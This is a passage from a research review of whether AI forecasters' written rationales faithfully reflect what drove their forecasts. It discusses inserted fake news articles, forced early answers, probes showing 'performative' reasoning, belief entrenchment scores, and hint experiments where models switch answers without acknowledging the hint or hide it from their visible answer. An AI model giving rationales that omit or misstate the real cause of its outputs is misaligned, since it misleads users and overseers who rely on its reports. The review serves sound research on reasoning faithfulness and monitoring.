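Suppose the chance of a cut is 0.05 if the governor really has ruled one out, and 0.70 otherwise. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the report should answer about 0.08, and one who is 50% sure should answer about 0.38. Even a forecaster who gives the report a 31% chance of being true should answer just below 0.5, which would count as a reversal. The reversal rate therefore can't show whether the models discounted the article at all. Checking that requires looking at the size of the change or reading the rationale.

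### What the rationales admitted

Zhang and Stadie used Gemini 3.7 Flash to assess the rationales for the stock forecasts. Of the rationales from the simple systems, which made one forecast from one set of passages, 95% gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it had happened. As with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the rationales mostly acknowledged the article's influence.

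The prompt asked for the number first and then a rationale of two or three sentences, so the written rationale couldn't have produced the number, although a model may have reasoned privately before writing either. The rationale still usually named the right cause. The rationales lacked doubt about the evidence even though the prompt warned that it might be unreliable and included an instruction to weigh it critically.

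In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the invented articles, but also for 46% of the genuine passages, so a yes is weak evidence of fabrication. If one passage in a hundred were fabricated, a yes would raise the probability of fabrication from 1% to only about 2%. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models found it 94% of the time, so they could evidently tell which passage was the most suspicious. But a forecaster normally has no reason to assume that one of its sources is false, so it's not clear that the rationales concealed a doubt that ought to have affected the forecast.

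These audits check whether the rationale names the article that moved the forecast, but not whether the other reasons in it made any difference, which faithfulness also requires. In the Disney example, a system that averaged eight forecasts predicted a rise of 1.4% before the invented article was added and a fall of 2.4% after. One of the original forecasts cited revenue growth and a record opening for a Toy Story film. One of the later ones cited the invented fine, but also threats to a broadcasting licence, a patent injunction and hot weather in Florida.

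Those last three problems were presumably already in the news when seven of the eight forecasts were positive. The rationale mentions the fine, so it passes the audit, but it may give the other problems more weight than they had. To find out, a researcher would have to combine the two kinds of test, inserting the fine and then removing the licence story.

### Doubts that never reach the number

The mismatch between the rationales and the probabilities was clearer when the evidence conflicted. For 41 of the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie inserted two invented articles that supported opposite directions. The judge found that 83% of the rationales mentioned the conflict, compared with 11% when there was only one invented article. Yet none of the 614 rationales hedged on the direction, and those that mentioned the conflict accompanied a decisive probability as often as those that didn't.

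The forecasts became larger. Without either article, 68% were too small to act on. With one article or both, 31% were. With both, the median forecast was nearly twice the original.

In one example, the original forecast was a 0.6% rise in the share price of the chip company Texas Instruments over five days. The model then received two invented articles, one about a large supply contract and the other about an antitrust lawsuit. When the contract came first, the model predicted a rise of 4.0%, and its rationale was that the contract would probably outweigh the lawsuit. When the lawsuit came first, it predicted a fall of 6.5%, and its rationale was that the lawsuit was the "dominant same-day evidence". Both rationales are plausible, but if the order of the articles caused the difference, neither includes the actual cause. The average of the two forecasts is a fall of 1.25%, which is smaller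 than the 1.5% move that Zhang and Stadie set as the threshold for a five-day forecast worth acting on.

This case is unusually clear. Over all 41 questions, swapping the order of the articles changed the share of forecasts that followed a given article by only about 9 percentage points, so the content usually mattered more than the order. Some of that difference could be chance, because each order was run only once.

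The main result also has limitations. All 614 rationales come from just 41 questions, all of them about shares. The judge was one of the language models that made the forecasts, though a researcher checked some of its labels. The models were also forecasting returns rather than probabilities, and hedging is harder to define for returns. If a share is equally likely to rise by 4% or fall by 6%, the average outcome is a fall of 1%, but either large move is a better guess at what will happen. The prompt didn't specify whether to give the average or a likely outcome. When forecasting a probability, a forecaster who can't decide between yes and no has an obvious answer near 0.5. The finding may not apply to probabilities, so someone should repeat the experiment with them.

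A different kind of gap appeared in a reconstruction of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, in which a supervisor model reviews the forecasts of ten agents. In 29% of the runs with an invented article, the supervisor's rationale noted weak sourcing, such as that only one news wire had reported the event. But the system replaces the agents' average with the supervisor's own forecast only when the supervisor has high confidence, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In nearly all the other runs, the supervisor's doubt could not affect the result. This gap results from how the system combines forecasts and is weak evidence about how the model reasons. It can still mislead readers, because a rationale that stresses weak sourcing suggests that the forecast allows for it.

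Further evidence that models can mention a problem without acting on it comes from outside forecasting. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small models a mixture of sound and misleading documents on subjects such as health and finance, then asked for a recommendation. The model that acknowledged contradictions most often (51% of the time) also gave dangerous recommendations most often (67%), while the model that acknowledged them least (12%) gave the fewest dangerous recommendations (18%). These figures are rough because acknowledgement was measured by a keyword search in which the word "however" accounted for much of the total, and the automated judges agreed poorly with people. A check by human readers did support the general finding.

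Newer models differ widely in whether they use a weakness they recognize in the evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models reports from two sources that disagreed, along with each source's record of past accuracy. They asked which source had the better record and, separately, which report the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always changed its choice of report to match. For two of the Qwen models, adding to the prompt a principle for weighing the evidence increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 percentage points.

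### Weaker responses to real news

All these insertions produced large effects, but an experiment with real news suggests the opposite problem. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. They took new comments from human forecasters as signs that something had happened, searched for news from the week before each comment, and kept the article closest to it in meaning.

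Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened, without news, and another as of the day of the article, with the article's title and headline. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The six models had between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is very small by current standards.

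In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the models' stated probabilities moved the same way as the crowd's in only 22–35% of cases, when choosing at random among up, down and no change would give 33%. This is less favourable than their conclusion that models often move in the right direction but not nearly far enough. The models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, and the best reached 49%. Some of them could apparently recognize the direction without producing two probabilities that reflected it. The larger models also tended to answer that the forecast should not change, which is some evidence that they respond weakly to news.

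The comparison with the crowd is imperfect, partly because the crowd's change covers everything that happened between the question's opening and the article's date, while the model received one headline. A model that responded perfectly to the headline would often move less than the crowd did. But when the researchers also gave the models all the earlier headlines, agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for one of the two better models and from 34% to 30% for the other. So missing news doesn't fully explain the low agreement, at least for models this small.

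EvolveCast's scales also make it hard to tell how far the models moved. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift from 0.60 to 0.65. EvolveCast converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns certainty into 0.73, which makes it hard to compare the size of the crowd's shifts with the models'. Its main measure of size is a squared error, which can be equally large whether a model moves too little or too much. EvolveCast is reasonable evidence that small models follow real news poorly, but only weak evidence about how far their shifts fall short.

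The crowd may be an imperfect standard. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compares betting prices during basketball games with what the score and remaining time implied. The prices moved in the right direction after each event but not far enough, and kept drifting over the next several minutes. If the Metaculus crowd is also slow, a model that matched it would respond too little to new information.

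### Why one article can move a forecast more than real news does

Model size can't explain the difference between the two sets of results. In EvolveCast, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 moved its probabilities in the same direction as the crowd in only 26% of cases. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size responded strongly when *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) gave it full articles on 500 questions from ForecastBench. Five articles written to support a yes raised its average forecast by 0.215, compared with only 0.036 for five balanced articles on the same topics.

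An article's effect seems to depend on whether it supports an answer. The forecasting system also rated each article's relevance to the question from 1 to 6, and the articles written for the questions averaged 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. Most real news about a central bank concerns something else, such as a slight fall in inflation or a speech by a junior official. An article written for the question reports the one event that would nearly settle it. Lu and Zhang suspect that their models treat any text on the topic as strong evidence, but the small effect of the balanced articles suggests that the text also has to favour one answer. Labelling the articles as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website produced the same shift.

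It is sensible to revise a probability more when the evidence is stronger, and a medical study suggests that language models can do this. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Stronger evidence of deterioration produced a larger revision in 99.9% of cases, while neutral or repeated information had little effect on average. A larger revision can still be the wrong size, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability.

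Part of the difference also comes from how researchers measure the response. Reversal counts only forecasts that had opposed the article, and models may overreact most in those cases. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that advice against a model's answer changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, compared with 1.1 times for advice that agreed. Reversal also doesn't measure how far a forecast moved. If the evidence justified 0.90, a move from 0.45 to 0.55 would still count as a full reversal in one experiment, but could count as an insufficient response in the other.

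Models may also give too little weight to what they believed before reading the prompt. In a check described in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong initial belief received 25 facts in favour of a claim and 25 against. Its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion, whereas formally combining its initial belief with the evidence would have left it at 0.74. A single one-sided article would easily move such a forecaster, and a mixture of supporting and opposing news stories would pull it towards 0.5. Underweighting initial beliefs would explain the strong responses to the invented articles, but not the poor results with single headlines in EvolveCast, which are more likely due to the headlines' lack of detail.

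*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' rule, so the EvolveCast results probably overstate the problem for current systems. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared models' forecasts with market prices that the models could see, found that some fairly large models were still cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to avoid extreme probabilities. GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed the same tendency less strongly and stayed closer to the market prices. A model with this habit would respond too little to genuine news that should raise a forecast from 0.90 to 0.98, but it might still cross 0.5 easily when an article contradicted its forecast.

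The most useful next experiment would insert real articles of similar length but different strengths, and record both how much the forecast changes and whether the rationale mentions the article. EvolveCast used real news but didn't examine rationales, and the experiments that did examine them used articles likely to dominate the rationales. A rationale of two or three sentences will almost certainly mention a $2.5 billion fine, but it may omit a minor story that moves the forecast by three points. If a forecast depends on ten such stories, its rationale could leave out most of what shaped it.

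## Whether the written reasoning produces the forecast or follows it

In the experiments with invented stock news, the prompt asked for the number first, so the rationale couldn't have produced it. Most forecasters instead write a reasoning trace first and then a probability. Even in that order, the trace may not have led to the probability, because the model may have been ready to give the same answer before it wrote anything.

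### Making the model answer at once

One way to check whether the written reasoning produces the forecast is to make the model answer without it. Sarfati and colleagues did this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model than the 8B version they used in their tests with removed and inserted articles. The model normally writes its reasoning in a marked block, closes the block, and then gives a short answer and its confidence. To get a *forced answer*, the researchers added an empty, closed reasoning block after the prompt, followed by the marker that opens the answer. The model still reads the whole prompt, but it has to write the answer next.

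The model answered each question ten times with reasoning and ten times without. The main test set had 302 questions. Two further sets, based on Al Jazeera's coverage, differed in theme and format from the model's training questions.

| | Main test set | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer matches the usual answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

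Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the others. Among the questions that the model got wrong when forced to answer without reasoning, reasoning changed 28% of the answers, but usually to a different wrong answer (24%) rather than the right one (4%). The other 72% stayed the same.

The 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two sets of runs with reasoning would agree. Even if the model reasons every time, its most common answer will sometimes differ from one set of ten runs to another. With the 8B model, a single run gave the question's most common answer between 30% and 66% of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. If two sets of runs with reasoning agreed on, say, 80% of questions, reasoning would account for much less than the 33% of answers that changed.

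The correlation of 0.90, on the other hand, makes reasoning look less important than it may be. If confidence has a standard deviation of σ across questions, the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of roughly

σ × √(2 × (1 − 0.90)) ≈ 0.45σ.

With σ = 0.25, that is 0.11, and about two thirds of the questions would shift by more than 0.05, which the same researchers treated as a real influence when they removed articles. Some of the shift would be noise between runs, but reasoning could still matter for individual forecasts even though average confidence hardly changes.

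Confidence also stayed oddly similar even though a third of the answers changed. It probably reflects how hard the question looks rather than how well the model has supported its answer.

The forced answers also help identify when reasoning is worth the extra text. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the main test questions into thirds by how widely the model's probability was spread over possible answers before it reasoned. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third with the least spread, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the third with the most spread. The gain was as large in the most uncertain third as in the middle one, although the researchers conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle. Each third had only about 100 questions, too few to be confident in any of these differences. A classifier that used the forced answers to decide when to skip reasoning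 saved 30–47% of the generated text with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### A rationale can be true without being the cause

Suppose a model forecasts a 0.70 chance of a rate cut whether or not it writes out its reasoning first, and its rationale cites the price on a prediction market. The model evidently didn't need to write the rationale to reach 0.70. But the market price was in the prompt, so the model could have used it before writing anything, and the rationale may still correctly identify what influenced the forecast.

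If a model gives the same forecast when it is made to answer before writing any reasoning, that is evidence that the written reasoning didn't produce the forecast. It isn't evidence that the reasoning is false, since people can also recognize something quickly and then explain correctly what they recognized. If the rationale cites a market price, for example, removing the price from the prompt and forcing an early answer again would show whether the price affected the forecast, and so whether the rationale is right to cite it.

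Still, an early answer changes how a reader should use the rationale. A mistake in the reasoning, such as miscounting the days until the deadline, is a reason to distrust the forecast if the reasoning produced it, but may be harmless if the model already had its number. In the second case, a careful argument is also no sign that the forecast came from careful thought.

If a model gives the same probability when forced to answer without written reasoning, this shows that it could have reached its forecast without the text, but doesn't quite prove that the text had no effect. The model might guess 0.70 immediately and also reach 0.70 by reasoning in writing, in which case either route would be enough. To test whether the text affects the forecast, a researcher would have to alter the reasoning partway through, for example by changing the base rate it cites, and check whether the final probability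 follows the altered text.

### Recall questions and hard questions

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning trace shows when it settles on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using two multiple-choice exams rather than forecasts. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the researchers, including Sarfati, also worked on the Eternis experiments.

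Boppana and colleagues cut each reasoning trace at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They made the model answer immediately. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations. Finally, they showed the partial trace to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text had reached an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model is still writing out deliberation after its answer is settled. They call this *performative* reasoning.

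On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

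On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the reader's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rose over the trace, where 0 means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on recall questions and 0.01 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so that model's reasoning was partly performative even on the hard science questions. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on their answers to the recall questions later than the full model did.

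Some of the gap on recall questions may come from the ordinary way people explain a choice. A writer can discuss each option before naming the best one without misleading anyone, even though a reader can't tell from the first half which option the writer will choose. The example above is more troubling because the model wrote that it still had to recall something its activations already contained.

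Changes of direction in the text were somewhat informative about shifts in the probe's prediction. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations appeared in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. These figures only partly support the paper's summary that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. The shifts also did not reliably come just before or after the changes of direction. In some examples, though, the connection was clear. On a question about Python, the probe favoured an answer that was right for an old version of the language. Then the trace noted that the question specified the new version, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer.

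Forecasting could resemble either exam. The smaller Eternis model answered correctly 86–94% of the time when a news article in the prompt contained the right answer, and 26–33% of the time when none did. Finding a name in an article is close to recall, which may be why reasoning added so little in those experiments. Estimating a probability from a base rate, a deadline and several conflicting reports takes more steps, so the written reasoning probably matters more there.

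### Predictable changes of belief

Even if a trace changes the model's belief, the direction of the change may be predictable. A model that starts with a view and then lists arguments for it will tend to end with a stronger version of that view. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this that doesn't require knowing how events turned out.

It relies on a property of rational belief. Suppose the chance of a rate cut is 0.70 and the governor speaks tomorrow. There is a 60% chance that the speech will raise the probability to 0.90 and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 0.40. The expected probability after the speech is

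0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70,

which is the same as today's. If it were higher, the forecaster should already have raised the forecast. In general, if b is the starting belief and Δb is the later change, a rational forecaster satisfies

E[Δb | b] = 0.

A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. To test for it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes across many questions:

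Δb = β₀ + M × b + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. With bars for averages, the usual least-squares estimate is

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − Δb̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ (bᵢ − b̄)².

For a rational forecaster, the slope of belief change against starting belief should be about zero. A positive slope means that higher starting beliefs come with larger upward changes, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

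Their forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market. Six models reasoned step by step without searching for news. Some runs had no special instruction, some told the model to think critically, and some told it to argue only for what it already believed. These are the scores per reasoning step:

| | No instruction | Think critically | Defend existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
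| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

All 18 scores were positive, and 15 differed significantly from zero. When two copies of a model debated each other instead of reasoning step by step, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Scores for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.037 on forecasting and were higher on two less factual tasks, averaging 0.103 for debates about opinions and 0.086 for decisions on academic papers.

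A slope of 0.037 is small for one step but adds up. If beliefs drift away from 0.5 at that rate, a belief of 0.80 reaches about 0.93 after ten steps.

The relation to accuracy is less certain. Across models and instructions, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. On the line fitted to the forecasting results, the Brier score was slightly better than always guessing 0.5 would get when the Martingale Score was zero, and slightly worse when it was 0.04. This is a correlation across experimental set-ups, a third of which instructed the model to ignore opposing arguments, though He and colleagues describe it as entrenchment harming accuracy. They controlled for the model and instruction in some analyses. Their data also show that reasoning moved beliefs slightly towards the truth on average.

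A positive score is not always bad, because a forecaster that starts out hedging should move away from 0.5. Platt scaling, which corrects for hedging, turned 0.70 into 0.78 in the earlier example, and it would turn 0.30 into 0.22. Between those two points, the slope of the change against the starting probability is about 0.4, roughly the total of ten steps at 0.037 each. A positive slope shows that the starting and final beliefs can't both be sensible, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

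To measure beliefs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning steps and fill in a probability after each one, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. They didn't use probabilities stated by the forecasting model. Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.72–0.88. But these scores measure how the text would move a reader, and the model's own forecast could have stayed fixed throughout. They are therefore good evidence that traces build a one-sided case, but weaker evidence that writing the case changed the model's forecast.

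The forced answers from Eternis-Forecaster 32B are partly consistent with this. For two thirds of the questions, reasoning made the model more likely to give its leading answer, though its stated confidence barely changed.

DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was significantly less prone to entrenchment in a combined analysis of all the tasks, and its changes of belief were more likely to be towards the truth. Most current forecasters are reasoning models, so the average scores probably overstate their entrenchment.

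### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

If written reasoning produced good forecasts, asking for more of it should improve them. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, all models from 2024. The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions under 38 prompts. The control prompt asked for a probability in a fixed format. Each of the others added an instruction, such as to explain the reasoning step by step, to start from a base rate, or to imagine that the forecast had failed.

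Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so this would be a gain of about 5%. In the main analysis, no prompt significantly improved accuracy, and two made it worse. One of these, which asked for Bayesian reasoning, raised the Brier score by 0.030. A simpler analysis found small benefits from three prompts, two of them about base rates.

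A second experiment added longer prompts, including some from earlier forecasting research, and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several hypothetical conditions, worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

Some of these instructions changed the forecasts. Under the control prompt, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points from 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this distance to 17.2 points, and asking for Bayesian reasoning raised it to 19.9. The more extreme forecasts were hardly more accurate, which is roughly what one would expect if the extra text mainly strengthened an initial view.

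This doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. The models had no news search, so they had little evidence to reason about. The control prompt also didn't forbid reasoning, so a model could write several paragraphs before its forecast, in which case both conditions included reasoning.

This second problem is common. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning before its "direct" answer. They then tested 36 models. The most accurate model gained 2.7 points from reasoning over answers it was only asked to give directly, and 16.0 points over answers it was forced to give directly. The Eternis experiment used forced answers, so this problem doesn't explain its small gain, but it could explain part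 of the small effect in the prompt study.

Newer models also depend more on their reasoning. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which models forecast events during a replay of the news, includes runs of GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. With no reasoning, its probabilities were extremely poor, but its answers suffered less. More effort improved both until the gains levelled off at the high settings. The models' reasoning traces contained long passages about which probability to give.

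That result conflicts with the Eternis finding that confidence is nearly the same without reasoning. Eternis trained its model to forecast from a fixed set of articles, which may have taught it to judge its confidence while reading. GPT-5.5 is a general model and had to choose its own searches, so turning off reasoning may also have left it with worse evidence. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports a difference between training and prompting. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3, which was trained to reason, by about 5 points, while prompting Llama 3.1 to reason lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%.

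So we can't generalize from Eternis-Forecaster 32B to every forecaster. But a model that forecasts poorly without written reasoning may still write unfaithful reasoning, because it could need the space to work out its answer and still omit an article that affected the forecast.

### Making the forecast pass through the text

A designer can build a forecaster that has to rely on what it writes, instead of asking whether a trace mattered. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that partly does this, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. It keeps a written *belief state* with a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and open questions.

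At each step the model reads its history, rewrites the belief state and chooses an action, such as searching the web or opening a page. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The model can submit a forecast at any time and has at most ten steps. The system normally runs five times on each question and combines the results.

Murphy shows one of five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model's probability started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after the first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when the model learned of the president's executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches, the last of which indicated that WorldAtlas used static map images. The model then submitted 0.28, on the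 grounds that static sites take years to update. WorldAtlas did not make the change, and the five runs averaged 0.57.

A reader can follow this forecast much more easily than a single long trace. But the largest late change, from 0.65 to 0.28, came in the last round of reasoning. Murphy attributes it to the model combining concerns that had built up earlier but that the written belief state did not yet reflect. So for most of the run, the belief state left out some of what would decide the forecast.

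Murphy tested whether the belief state helps by running the same system without it on about 400 ForecastBench questions. The scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Always guessing 0.5 scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

| | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
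| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

The belief state clearly helped the two Gemini models, but not GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement came on questions from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, where the prompt included the market price or crowd forecast. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 78.9 to 84.2, equivalent to its Brier score falling from about 0.045 to 0.025.

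It isn't clear that the written evidence caused the improvement. Without a belief state, the model did worse on those questions than the 81.5 it would have scored by ignoring its own research and copying the price or crowd forecast. With one, its five runs also agreed much more closely, with the standard deviation between them falling from 0.094 to 0.030. The belief state may have helped mainly by keeping the model from straying too far from the price. Murphy also suggests that it may lead to better searches, but leaves the cause open.

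In the standard version, the model can always look back at its earlier searches, so it could ignore the belief state. Murphy also ran an experiment with a short-memory version, which is more informative about the text. After each step, the software deletes all earlier search results and reasoning, leaving only the original prompt, the latest belief state and the latest action with its result. A fact from the third search can then influence a forecast at the eighth step only if the model has kept it, or its effect on the probability, in the belief state.

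If the belief state were a poor summary, this version should have done worse. On the 92 questions where both versions completed all their runs, it scored 75.1 and the standard version scored 72.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4, so the short memory may not help, but it is unlikely to reduce accuracy much.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that written text can carry the information behind a forecast, but it has two gaps. First, the final forecast may not have needed the earlier searches, since the original prompt contained the market price and the last search result was still available. Second, the belief state contains a probability as well as the evidence, so the model could have reused that number and made little use of the words. A researcher could test this by swapping the evidence for and against while keeping the probability fixed, and then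 changing only the probability.

Even complete success on that test would not guarantee that every belief state is faithful. Because its memory is short, the model gets old evidence only through the text, but it reads the newest search result directly at each step. It can raise its probability because of one sentence in that result and write down a different reason. The next step would then start from the higher probability and the wrong explanation.

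*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes another structured system, which breaks a forecast into factors and searches for evidence on each. Researchers ran GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions at different levels of reasoning effort. At the low setting, a plain system that reasons and searches became much less accurate, while the structured one remained comparatively stable. Some of the work a model otherwise does in a long free-form trace can apparently move into a structure readers can inspect.

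Murphy tried a stricter design, in which software calculates the forecast from written scores. After each search, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, r(1), and how typical if it were not, r(0). The search then changes the logarithm of the odds by

α × log[(r(1) + 0.5) / (r(0) + 0.5)],

where α is below 1 so that searches that repeat the same news don't count too heavily. With ratings of 8 and 4 and α = 0.35, a forecast of 0.50 rises to about 0.56. Here the reader knows exactly how much each search contributed, because nothing else can affect the number after the starting probability, though the model might still give a rating for reasons it doesn't state.

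For now, forecasts that a reader can trace completely are noticeably less accurate. On 80 questions, the starting probabilities alone had a Brier score of about 0.136. The best version of this calculation reached 0.117, and the ordinary belief state reached 0.088 with the same searches. The calculation achieved only about 40% of the belief state's improvement, even though Murphy chose α on the same questions, which makes the calculation's score look better than it should.

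## Market prices, remembered outcomes and other influences a rationale can leave out

When software calculates a forecast from written scores, only those scores can affect it. An ordinary language model forecaster reads everything in its prompt and also draws on what it learned in training. The removal and insertion tests covered news articles, which people expect a rationale to cite. But forecasts can also depend on influences that make a less impressive explanation, such as the price on a betting site or a memory of how the event turned out.

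### Planted hints

Researchers have mostly studied such influences with multiple-choice exams. They ask a question, record the answer, and then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and calculate

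acknowledgment rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

This is an insertion test in which the inserted text suggests an answer instead of reporting a fact about the subject.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' answers followed cues of this kind that their reasoning never mentioned. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Older models probably did worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training rarely mentioned the cues.

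*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The comparison of judging methods used the same cases. The table breaks down the results from the strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4, by type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
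|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size. They also depend heavily on the experiment. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. An acknowledgment rate measured on exam questions therefore may not apply to forecasts.

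Of the hints, the professor's opinion is the most like a market price, because both are someone else's estimate of the answer. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor's opinion, but by Claude's standard only about half gave it as a reason. A count for market prices would also need to separate rationales that mention the price from those that give it as a reason.

A model may also acknowledge a hint in its reasoning trace but not in the answer the reader sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a slightly different selection of 10,506 cases from the same data and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. With GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words and none of the answers did.

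The size of this gap is uncertain. The search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a trace thousands of words long could easily contain for other reasons. The prompt also told the model to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves little room for explanation. Young suggests that training may teach models to leave hints out of their answers, but brevity would produce much of the same pattern. Brevity wouldn't explain why models differ so much, though, since about 80% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers did mention the hint. Customers of forecasting companies usually read a short summary, so they should worry about this gap even if the traces are fairly open.

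*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another experiment, in which thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" were inserted directly into a model's reasoning trace. The models' outputs changed sharply, which is direct evidence that written reasoning can affect an answer. But an explanation written after the reasoning can leave out a step that clearly mattered. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thought in only 35.3% of cases when the thought was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme. The rates for the much smaller Qwen3-8B were 14.2% and 1.0%.

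### The price in the prompt

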